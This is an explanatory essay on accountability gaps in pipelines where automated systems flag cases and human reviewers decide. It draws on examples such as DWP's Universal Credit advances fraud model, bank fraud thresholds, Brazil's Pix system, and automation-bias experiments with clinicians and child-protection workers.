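# Accountability gaps when automated recommendations pass to human reviewers

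## Decision pipelines and what accountability requires

Banks, benefits agencies, hospitals and insurers use automated systems to flag cases for review, such as a payment that resembles fraud or a patient whose readings suggest an infection. Usually the system recommends and a person decides. A decision pipeline is the whole sequence, from the data through the recommendation and human review to an action that affects someone. Organisations like this arrangement because software can sort far more cases than staff could read, and a person still checks for mistakes at the end. But when a decision harms someone, it can be hard to say who is accountable. The reviewer may have seen little of the relevant information, the manager who runs the system has probably never heard of the case, and the company that built the software may have no dealings with the person harmed.

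### One request, from data to decision

In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025, worth £0.8 billion, or just under £600 each. It uses a machine-learning model to look for fraudulent requests and describes the steps in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025.

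When a request comes in, the benefit system sends details of the claim to the model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances. The model returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP says only that "high risk" requests go to a member of staff; Counsel, a magazine for barristers, adds that the system flags requests that score above a threshold. This reviewer looks at the available information and approves or declines the request before DWP pays any money. DWP mixes the flagged requests with a control group, shows the reviewer no risk rating, and does not disclose that a model made the referral. This secrecy makes sense because reviewers cannot defer to a score they have not seen.

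Requests that a reviewer approves take a median of one day longer than those DWP approves automatically. If the reviewer declines a request, the claimant may ask again, and the underlying benefit claim goes ahead separately. DWP withholds the number of people the model scores, but Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* puts it at around a million in a year. Refusals are far rarer. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's most senior official told MPs that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests the model had flagged as high-risk over three years, which saved less than £5 million.

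DWP writes in its record that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard", but this appears to be wrong for a refused advance. A case note by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) shows that advances fall under the Payments on Account of Benefit Regulations 2013. Paragraph 14 of *Schedule 3 Decisions Against Which No Appeal Lies* removes the right to appeal decisions under those regulations, except decisions about setting the payments against later benefit. Turn2us gives the same account in *How do I challenge a Universal Credit advance decision?*, which it last reviewed in February 2026, two months after DWP published its record. Claimants can ask DWP to reconsider a refusal, but they cannot then appeal. Unless a claimant seeks judicial review, DWP is the last body to consider its own refusal.

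The same roles recur in other pipelines, though other organisations fill them differently.

| Role | In the advance case | What the role does |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None: DWP lists no third party | Builds, supplies or runs the system for the deployer |
| Deployer | DWP | Uses the system to make its own decisions |
| System owner | The head of DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service | Answers for how the pipeline is designed, changed and monitored |
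| Reviewer | A DWP employee | Accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation in one case |
| Affected person | The claimant | Supplies the data and lives with the result |
| Appeal body | DWP itself, on reconsideration; for most benefit decisions, a tribunal | Looks at the decision again and can replace it |

### What it means to be accountable

Most of this literature starts from a definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave when writing about the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has a duty to explain and justify some conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a professional tribunal, a superior or even a journalist.

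Under this definition, a press release does not count as accountability, because its issuer chooses what to tell and nobody in particular can question the issuer. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose any, and they need not be legal penalties. Bovens has in mind ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. In his later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes this mechanism from a looser use of the word, which refers to a virtue in officials and organisations. An agency can sincerely consider itself accountable in that looser sense even when a refused claimant has nowhere to take a question.

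One pipeline can contain several such relationships. When DWP's senior official wrote to MPs about the model's savings, he was an actor and they were his forum, but his letter concerned the programme as a whole and not any claimant's refusal. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) list four things to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a review by Maranke Wieringa that describes accountability for algorithmic systems as "networked", with many actors who must each explain their own part.

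Accountability overlaps with several other ideas and is often confused with them. One is causal responsibility, which concerns only who or what brought the outcome about. A clerk who mistypes a claimant's date of birth may cause a refusal and never be called to explain it. Conversely, Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may designate people as accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because they hold a senior position, have the money to pay, or can give an explanation.

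Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. A reviewer who denies a valid claim out of spite deserves blame even if the claimant never finds out and no forum asks for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most philosophers set for moral responsibility: a causal connection to the outcome with some control over it, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise.

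Legal liability is exposure to compensation or penalties. A bank can settle a claim by compensating the customer without admitting fault or explaining its decision. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) grants that liability gives organisations a reason to take care, but only if they turn it into controls and records before the system acts. Otherwise it arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact". That seems a sound reply to people who think holding the deployer liable is enough in pipelines of this kind, where an individual loss is often a few hundred pounds and few people will sue over it.

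DWP's record illustrates transparency. Anyone can read it, and it discloses a good deal, though it withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the scale of its use under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The record does not give readers the power to make anyone respond if they want to know more or think the department has the appeal rules wrong. This is why Bovens counts openness as only a precondition of accountability.

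### Four conditions for answering

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a person who supervises an automated system reduces its risks, and their answer is close to the philosophers' list. They conclude that the person needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three together suffice for moral responsibility. Neither list includes a duty to explain oneself to somebody, which is central to Bovens's definition, or treats an employer's permission as a separate matter, which it often is in an organisation. Together, these ideas give four conditions: control over the outcome, knowledge of what matters, authority to change the decision, and a duty to answer for it.

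Control means the person could have changed the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's interventions by default. The reviewer of an advance has this control, since DWP pays nothing until the reviewer decides.

The knowledge condition requires reviewers to know enough to notice when something is wrong and how to correct it, but they do not need to understand the model's mathematics.

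Authority, unlike control, comes from the organisation. A fraud analyst may have a button that releases a blocked payment but be forbidden to press it without a supervisor's consent. The analyst then has physical control but no authority. A director with the authority to release any payment has lost control if they learn of a blocked rent payment a week after the rent was due.

The duty to answer requires a forum that can call on the person, as well as a sense of obligation in the person called.

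The conditions also affect one another, at least in how people experience them. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on human oversight in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured only these perceptions, so it leaves open how much participants knew. Still, an organisation that gives its reviewers no meaningful choice should expect them to stop seeing the outcome as theirs.

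An accountability gap is a harmful outcome for which nobody met all four conditions: control, knowledge, authority and duty. The idea is wider than the philosopher Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap", which concerns machines so complex that people can no longer control them. An accountability gap can also open around a simple scoring model that its makers fully understand, because the four conditions can be split among different people.

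The advance case shows how that could happen. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) reported that the model flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from claimants aged 35 to 44, although those flags were less often correct. DWP decided to retrain the model. Suppose a reviewer wrongly declines an honest request from someone in one of those groups. The reviewer had control and authority over that request, and perhaps all the knowledge needed to judge it. But if the claimant asks why they were picked out, the reviewer cannot say, because DWP has hidden the model's part in the referral. The system owner could answer in general terms but has presumably never seen the file. According to DWP's record, there is "no distinct process for the model" through which the claimant could put the question to anyone who knows.

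DWP counts a referral as correct when the reviewer refuses payment, so a wrongful refusal enters the statistics as a success for the model. The system owner will not learn of the error unless a reconsideration or some other check uncovers it.

### Nobody answers, or the wrong person does

People who complain that a system is unaccountable tend to confuse two failures. One is that nobody answers for a harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computerisation would produce more and more harms for which no one accepts responsibility, whether from honest puzzlement or deliberate avoidance, and Cooper and colleagues take up her concern. One reason is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who did what when many people contributed.

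Sometimes the wrong person is held accountable. *No One to Blame* (2026), a classification of the conditions that defeat accountability for AI, lists two ways this can happen. In "blame deflection", actors push accountability onto others. In "nominal responsibility", someone is formally responsible for a decision or a system but has no authority over it. Reviewers are exposed to both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who reviews three hundred of a system's proposals a day, or about one every minute and a half over eight hours. On its reading of European data protection law, that person's approvals do not shift accountability away from the organisation. A reviewer in this position is what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*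 (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement.

It matters whether nobody is answering for a decision or the wrong person is being blamed, because the obvious remedy for the first problem, naming someone, can easily cause the second. An organisation can attach a reviewer's name to every decision in an afternoon, but this gives reviewers a duty to answer without giving them any more control, knowledge or authority. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and found that writers regularly call for human oversight without stating which human reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. The same questions apply to human review of fraud scores.

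### Case owners and system owners

If one accountable person is not enough, an organization can name a case owner, who answers for an individual decision, and a system owner, who answers for the pipeline that produces such decisions, including its threshold, data, staffing and error rate.

Government records tend to identify only the system owner. For the advances model, DWP lists the head of a service as "senior responsible owner", while the person who decides a request appears simply as "a DWP employee". DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* follows the same pattern for a model that predicts from the wording of a claimant's online message whether the sender may be at risk of harm, so that staff can reply to urgent messages sooner. The listed owner is the service owner for Working Age Services. If a desperate message waits for days because the model ranked it low, the case manager can fairly answer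 for the messages at the top of the list and how quickly they got a reply, but only the service owner can answer for the ranking or for the decision to order the work by it.

The two owners need different evidence. A case owner works from the file, but a system owner needs to know the rate at which the system flags people, the share it flags wrongly, and whether the errors fall on some groups more than others. A fault that is obvious at one level can be invisible at the other. One mistaken refusal looks to the reviewer like a hard call that went badly, and people suspect the threshold only after comparing several hundred such refusals.

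Bovens writes that a forum examining a large organisation can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, or judge each official on what that official contributed. He considers individual judgement the most morally adequate because the consequences match the contribution. In a decision pipeline, individual judgement favours the reviewer only if the forum can also see the other contributions, and the person who chose the threshold two years earlier is much harder to find than the reviewer whose decision is on file. This is a reason to name system owners in advance and give them real powers. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025) is a business school's advice page that offers no evidence for its claims, but it includes the useful question of who can pause deployment. A system owner who cannot do so is in much the same position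 as the analyst with the forbidden button.

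## What is settled before a person sees the case

Before a reviewer opens a case, other people have already made choices that affect its outcome. They have set the score at which the software flags a case, and therefore which cases nobody will read. They have ordered the queue, laid out the screen, and decided what happens if the reviewer never gets to the case.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What the reviewer can do about it |
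|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The deployer, sometimes starting from the vendor's setting | Complain that too many flags are wrong |
| Which cases pass unseen | The deployer, through the threshold and other rules | Nothing, since these cases never arrive |
| Order of the queue | The deployer's managers and the software's ranking | Sometimes take a case out of turn |
| What the screen shows | The vendor's or deployer's designers | Look elsewhere, if there is time |
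| Suggested action | The vendor and the deployer | Reject it in one case |
| Default action | The deployer or a regulator | Decide before it takes effect |

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to suggest enforcement actions to its staff. The department told Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, that "business rules" select a wide pool of records, which managers can narrow to suit their priorities. The tool then lists the results in order of priority, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. But the campaign group Privacy International, which has examined documents about the tool, found that officials have to explain only their rejections, so accepting is quicker.

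Deployers can change whose cases enter a review queue by dropping an earlier check, as the tax authority HMRC did with one of its benefit reviews, or by choosing which treatment requests go to denial review, as insurers do. Another rule may determine which cases go to someone more senior.

Queue order can matter as much as the score. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed alerts from software that looks for network intruders, with the queue capped at ten alerts. In one dataset, earlier alerts filled the queue, so the cap discarded both alerts that pointed to a real attack, even though four of the system's five models had agreed on them. A higher cap recovered both. The paper presents this as a counterexample, not a typical failure rate, and the same cap lost nothing in another dataset.

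A screen can leave out the one fact the reviewer needs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where the alarm system sent the monitoring office a short message that did not give the fire's exact location. The employee on duty, three days into the job, sent a guard who climbed to the wrong attic. Staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first detection. The system's default was to wait for a person rather than call the brigade itself, because French practice is to avoid false callouts.

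### What the threshold does to the queue

A hypothetical bank uses a filter to score 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. The filter catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 transactions. That gives the bank 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. If 40 reviewers work six hours each, they have about 79 seconds for each flag.

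The bank can move the threshold. The catch rates below for other thresholds are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which a stricter filter misses more fraud and bothers fewer honest customers.

| Threshold | Frauds missed | False flags | Flags that are right | Time per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 41 seconds |
| Current: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 79 seconds |
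| Higher: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 200 | 4,995 | 13.8% | 2.5 minutes |
| Much higher: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 400 | 999 | 37.5% | 9 minutes |

If the bank lowers its threshold, it flags 50 more frauds but also adds 9,990 false flags, about 200 for each extra fraud. It also halves the time reviewers have for each case, including the 900 frauds it was already flagging. Suppose reviewers with 79 seconds per case recognise 80% of those 900 frauds and so stop 720. At the lower threshold, they would have half the time and would need to recognise 76% of 950 frauds to stop as many. If their accuracy drops below that, the bank will stop fewer frauds than before, despite flagging more.

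No row is correct in itself. Missed frauds cost the bank or the victims money, while false flags leave honest customers with a blocked card, and the system owner has to decide how many false flags are worth accepting to avoid one missed fraud. According to *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021), New York's financial regulator requires banks to document the thresholds they use to monitor transactions and keep analysing whether those thresholds are still relevant.

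The 79 seconds are also an average, and flags do not arrive evenly. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) measured the share of events that an automated policy would send to human review in three datasets. In one, the average was 24%, below an illustrative limit of 30%, but the policy exceeded that limit in about 9% of observations. In another, the average was 46%, and the policy sent everything to review in at least 5% of observations.

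### When time runs out

Reviewers with too many cases can hurry, or they can leave some undecided. The default action then decides those cases.

Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, favours speed by default. A bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the payment settles unless someone has refused it, and the bank cannot then reverse it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this rule when a fraud team is short of staff. With six analysts, 2% of alerts expired before anyone had reviewed them, compared with 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three. The share of the victims' money that the bank stopped before it left fell from 57% with six analysts to 24% with three. These numbers depend on a median review time of six minutes, which the simulation assumed without a public source. The steep rise in expired alerts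 still matters, because a manager who cuts one post in six may expect to lose about a sixth of the reviews.

The timing of shifts mattered too. When Zeimarani and colleagues spread the same analyst hours evenly over the day instead of matching them to the flow of payments, 52% of alerts expired. They also tried raising the threshold as the queue lengthened, which, with three analysts, kept expiry to 12% and stopped 40% of the money. This rule sent fewer payments to review, so fewer alerts went unread partly because more payments were never flagged.

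In the bank example, if a proper review takes six minutes, 40 reviewers can finish 2,400 of the 10,890 flags. The bank's default determines what happens to the other 8,490. If the reviewers take cases at random, releasing the rest lets about 700 frauds through, while keeping the rest on hold leaves nearly 7,800 honest payments frozen, even though the reviewers do the same work in both cases.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a distinction by Baum and Laux that depends on this default. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a result without them, and "on the loop" if it would run anyway and they can only correct it. DWP reviewers are in the loop because no flagged advance goes out without a decision, so a backlog leaves claimants waiting for money. Pix analysts are on the loop, so payments go out unreviewed when there is a backlog.

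### The cases nobody reviews

The bank's filter leaves 989,110 transactions unflagged, 100 of them fraudulent. The bank can learn from its review queue that 8% of its flags are right. It cannot learn that the filter catches 90% of fraud, because the queue doesn't include the frauds the filter missed. If there had been 3,000 frauds that day and the filter had caught the same 900, the queue would have looked almost identical, but the filter would have caught only 30% of fraud.

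An earlier decision can determine which cases ever get a known outcome, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives pre-trial release and medical diagnosis as examples. The related problem in medicine is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as the distortion that arises when only selected patients receive the test that shows whether they are ill.

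Outcomes of cases that nobody reviews are also missing from the data used to train the next version of the model. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) examined child maltreatment hotlines, where the agency sees an outcome only if a worker decides to look into the report. In simulations that hid the outcomes of reports that workers did not look into, every method that learned from outcomes became less accurate. A fraud model that learns only from reviewed cases has the same weakness, since a kind of fraud it never flags will rarely appear in its training data.

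How much an organization learns about the cases its system misses depends on who else might notice them. Banks hear about some missed payment fraud because victims complain, though Zeimarani and colleagues treat the frauds that victims successfully contest as a lower bound. Nobody complains about receiving a benefit advance they should not have had, so a benefits agency does not learn about those misses this way.

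Random sampling of unflagged cases is the obvious remedy, but it requires many checks because missed frauds are rare. A random 10,000 of the bank's unflagged transactions would contain one fraud on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To estimate the miss rate with any precision, the bank would need something like 100,000 checks, which would take the whole team nine days at 79 seconds each. The smaller sample would take about a day and could still expose a bad filter. If the filter were missing 2,100 frauds, the 10,000 checks should turn up about 21. This works only if reviewers can recognise a fraud when they see one, so they need more than 79 seconds for each sampled case.

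DWP reports that its advances model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than its random control group. If this means that reviewers refuse flagged requests three times as often as random ones, a model that flagged 5% of requests would pick out 15% of those a reviewer would refuse, and most of the other 85% would never reach a reviewer. DWP does not publish the share it flags, so outsiders cannot calculate how many the model misses. DWP estimates fraud and error in advances at between £0m and £60m a year, and Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises a letter from DWP to MPs, notes that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the amount precisely.

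### Three ways to put a person in the loop

"Human in the loop" can describe a person who works through a decision with the software or one who can only switch it off. Chiodo and colleagues define the phrase more precisely using the oracle machine, an idea from the mathematics of computation. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, asks an outside source a question, and continues with whatever answer it gets. Here the source is a person, who may answer well or badly.

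In the taxonomy, a question is a "real query" if different answers send the program down different paths and those paths do not all allow the same set of outcomes. Asking an analyst to confirm a customer's name is not a real query if the payment stays blocked whatever the analyst types.

In **trivial monitoring**, the program makes no real queries. The person can only let it finish or stop it, like a driver whose route planner offers one route to take or leave. The program computes a total function whose output depends only on the input. In **endpoint action**, the program makes one real query at the end and the answer becomes the output, as when the driver picks from several routes. This is a many-one reduction. In **involved interaction**, the program makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can affect the next query. For example, the driver says only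 that they want to visit a sibling, and the planner prompts them for when they are travelling and what they need to bring, then may suggest the train. This is a Turing reduction, and it gives the person the most influence.

Chiodo and colleagues do not count stopping the program as one of its outcomes. This suits a self-driving car better than a benefit decision. For a claimant with no money for food, a stopped payment is an outcome, and often the harmful one. It makes more sense to count a refusal as an outcome too. The DWP reviewer's choice to approve or decline is then a real query, and the arrangement is endpoint action.

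An arrangement can also change from one type to another without anyone redesigning it. The German company SCHUFA sells credit scores to banks, which formally decide whether to lend. If a bank accepts everyone above a certain score and rejects everyone below it, its decision adds nothing to the score, and Chiodo and colleagues classify the result as trivial monitoring. Chaturvedi and colleagues found repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality in this way when reviewers have too much to do.

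The taxonomy describes what happens after the program refers a case to a person. The program never refers 989,110 of the bank's transactions, so a person reviews about 1% of cases and nobody reviews the other 99%. Someone could notice this from the position that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls "over the loop". A person in that position sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, but sees harm to individuals late.

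### Is there a trade-off between responsibility and explanation?

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction but argue that it has an unavoidable drawback. Each real query makes the program express something in terms a person can understand, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones and the decision is easier to explain. But as the chain grows, it becomes harder to tell which answer or calculation led to the harm. If the person makes only a single decision at the end, the process stays opaque but their part in it is clear. A deployer therefore has to choose between a clearer explanation and a clearer allocation of legal responsibility.

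The second half of this claim looks weak even for simple arrangements. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian under a setup that Chiodo and colleagues classify as trivial monitoring. The software took more than four seconds to detect an impending collision and warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Criminal liability fell on the operator, not Uber. Responsibility was easy to assign mostly because the operator was the last person who could have acted, and Chiodo and colleagues object to that result. The SCHUFA case involved a single step between score and loan, yet the EU's Court of Justice still had to settle whether the company or the bank had made the decision.

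A longer exchange with a program does not always blur responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues point out that if a program asks a fixed list of questions, it could in principle present them as one large question at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions amount to one choice among about a million options. An investigator with the software and the recorded answers could rerun the case, changing one answer at a time to see which ones altered the result. A caseworker's checklist of this kind would be easier to explain than a score alone, and no harder to trace.

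Courts can also assign liability when they cannot trace the cause, as Chiodo and colleagues' own proposal shows. British judges heard cases of workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could prove which employer's fibres had caused the cancer, so the judges imposed liability on each employer that had materially increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to the length of exposure. The same reasoning could apply to a deployer that gave its reviewers 41 seconds a case, even if involved interaction made causation hard to prove.

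The trade-off does arise in long, open-ended exchanges. If a caseworker spends half an hour working through a claim with a chatbot, a different answer in the second minute might have changed every later question. Even with a complete log, an investigator cannot know how the caseworker would have answered questions the chatbot never asked.

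## How reviewers respond to recommendations under time pressure

An analyst in the bank example has 79 seconds for each flagged payment. Suppose the filter flags a tenant's £900 payment to a new landlord. The analyst's screen shows "likely fraud, keep on hold", and a message from the tenant telling the bank about the move is two clicks away. The analyst may keep the payment on hold anyway, perhaps because they never open the message, or because they read it, believe it, and decide that releasing the payment is not worth the trouble. The rent is late in both cases, but the bank would need to fix a different problem in each.

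### How a reviewer comes to accept a wrong answer

The analyst sees the suggested answer before the evidence, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The analyst then looks for a reason why the payment can't be fraud, rather than asking what it is for, and a large sum going to a new payee doesn't supply such a reason. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which people who saw an AI recommendation before making their own judgement deferred to it more. The researchers had not expected the effect to be so clear in experienced clinicians.

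Automation bias then leads the analyst to stop reading before they reach the message that contradicts the suggestion, because the suggestion seems to settle the matter. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call this an error of commission, because the person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Black Box Warning*, a medical review, cites a study of software that reads heart tracings. Clinicians accepted its wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth the mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Two extra clicks may be enough to keep an analyst with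 79 seconds from checking.

Alert fatigue builds up over many cases. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how excessive or redundant warnings desensitise staff until they respond less to the critical ones. About eleven in twelve of the bank's flags are false, so analysts learn that careful checking rarely finds fraud. Fatigue usually leads people to dismiss a true alert, but it can also lead them to confirm a false one. A tired analyst is likely to choose whichever button is quicker, which delays honest customers' payments if that button keeps the hold in place.

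Overriding a recommendation also takes work, because the analyst may have to write a reason, phone the customer or find a supervisor. A two-minute note alone would use up the time for one and a half other cases. Home Office officials face a mild version of this, since they must explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation.

Finally, the analyst has to think about the consequences of a mistake. If they release the payment and it turns out to be fraud, the record shows that they overruled a correct warning. Holding an honest payment is recorded as following the system, and the analyst will probably never hear that the rent was late as a result.

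### Inattention and self-protection

Anchoring, automation bias and fatigue are failures of attention, but an analyst may review a payment carefully and still hold it to avoid paperwork or blame.

Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the rent payment is honest. The bank's performance scheme deducts 20 points for releasing a fraudulent payment and one point for holding an honest one. On average, the analyst loses 2 points by releasing the payment (10% of 20) and 0.9 by holding it (90% of 1). Under this scheme, analysts should release a payment only if they are more than about 95% sure it is honest, and the time an override takes raises that threshold. The scheme is working if a missed fraud really does 20 times as much harm as a wrongly held payment. But if the bank chose the penalties because it hears about frauds and not about late rent, its analysts are responding rationally to bad incentives,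 and a course on automation bias will not change what they do.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found some evidence of this kind of self-protection. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed some of the professionals who had taken part in an experiment on hiring and lending. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. Only 13 people volunteered for these follow-up sessions, which is too few to show how common the attitude is.

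Accountability can also make reviewers more careful. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on which decisions reviewers expect to explain. Reviewers who may have to justify any decision have a reason to check the evidence. If they have to justify only overrides, they can avoid explaining themselves by agreeing with the recommendation.

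A deployer can find out which problem it has by asking reviewers for a private opinion on a sample of cases, with no penalty attached, and comparing the answers with their official decisions. If the analyst privately says the rent payment is honest but officially holds it, the incentives are at fault. If the analyst gets it wrong both times, the bank should look at the screen, the time allowed and the analyst's training.

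### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure how far bad advice misleads people by planting errors in it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unmodified, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

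Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the gap was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large. The gap arose even though consulting the AI was optional and, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports, only about 70% of participants did so.

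The trial's control group had good advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. It does not show that these physicians would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did compare AI advice with no AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

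The best-known earlier experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the figures from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

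| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the figures measure how people react to bad advice, not how often a working system would mislead them.

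The most direct evidence on the effect of time pressure comes from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI and with and without time pressure. They made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of these, an expert whose independent estimate fell on one side of a 25% threshold followed the AI to the other side. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of all estimates made with AI. Time pressure made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. But when experts followed harmful advice, they moved further towards it under time pressure, scoring 0.65 on the study's index of reliance, compared with 0.58 without time pressure.

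*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a statistically significant rise in reliance under time pressure, although automation bias was not the main bias. AI support also seemed to reduce the drop in performance that time pressure caused in unaided work. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) suggests why hurried experts rely more on the AI. Pathologists normally gave more weight to advice that was close to their own estimate. Under time pressure, their confidence fell and this pattern weakened, so they were less likely to discount a suggestion because it differed from their estimate.

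Time pressure seems to make people rely more on advice, which helps when the advice is good. The measured effects are modest, but an experimental session can't reproduce the last hour of a shift in which a reviewer has already cleared 250 flags.

### When reviewers resist the machine

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on the county's hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. A glitch later caused some of the data behind the score to come back as zero, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and found that workers had been less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

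Workers overrode the model even when doing so took extra effort. If the model gave a child a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the county labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still recommend closing the case, but needed a supervisor's approval.

The workers also had good information besides the score. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, which probably included many of the facts that the glitch had turned into zeros. The bank analyst who sees only the score and the transaction has much less to check the score against. The errors in Allegheny were also often small, and the researchers could compare decisions only with the score the tool should have shown, so they could not tell whether each decision was right for the child.

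A later randomised trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), measured what happened to the children. It covered 4,681 reports to a child protection agency in another American county, where teams of about five workers had minutes to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% in the group with available scores, although the agency investigated the same proportion of families overall.

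The teams did not just investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation and to changes at home. Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score, and estimated that it would have done worse than the teams' judgement. The comparison with an algorithm working alone is also an estimate, because the agency could not legally or practically use one without human reviewers.

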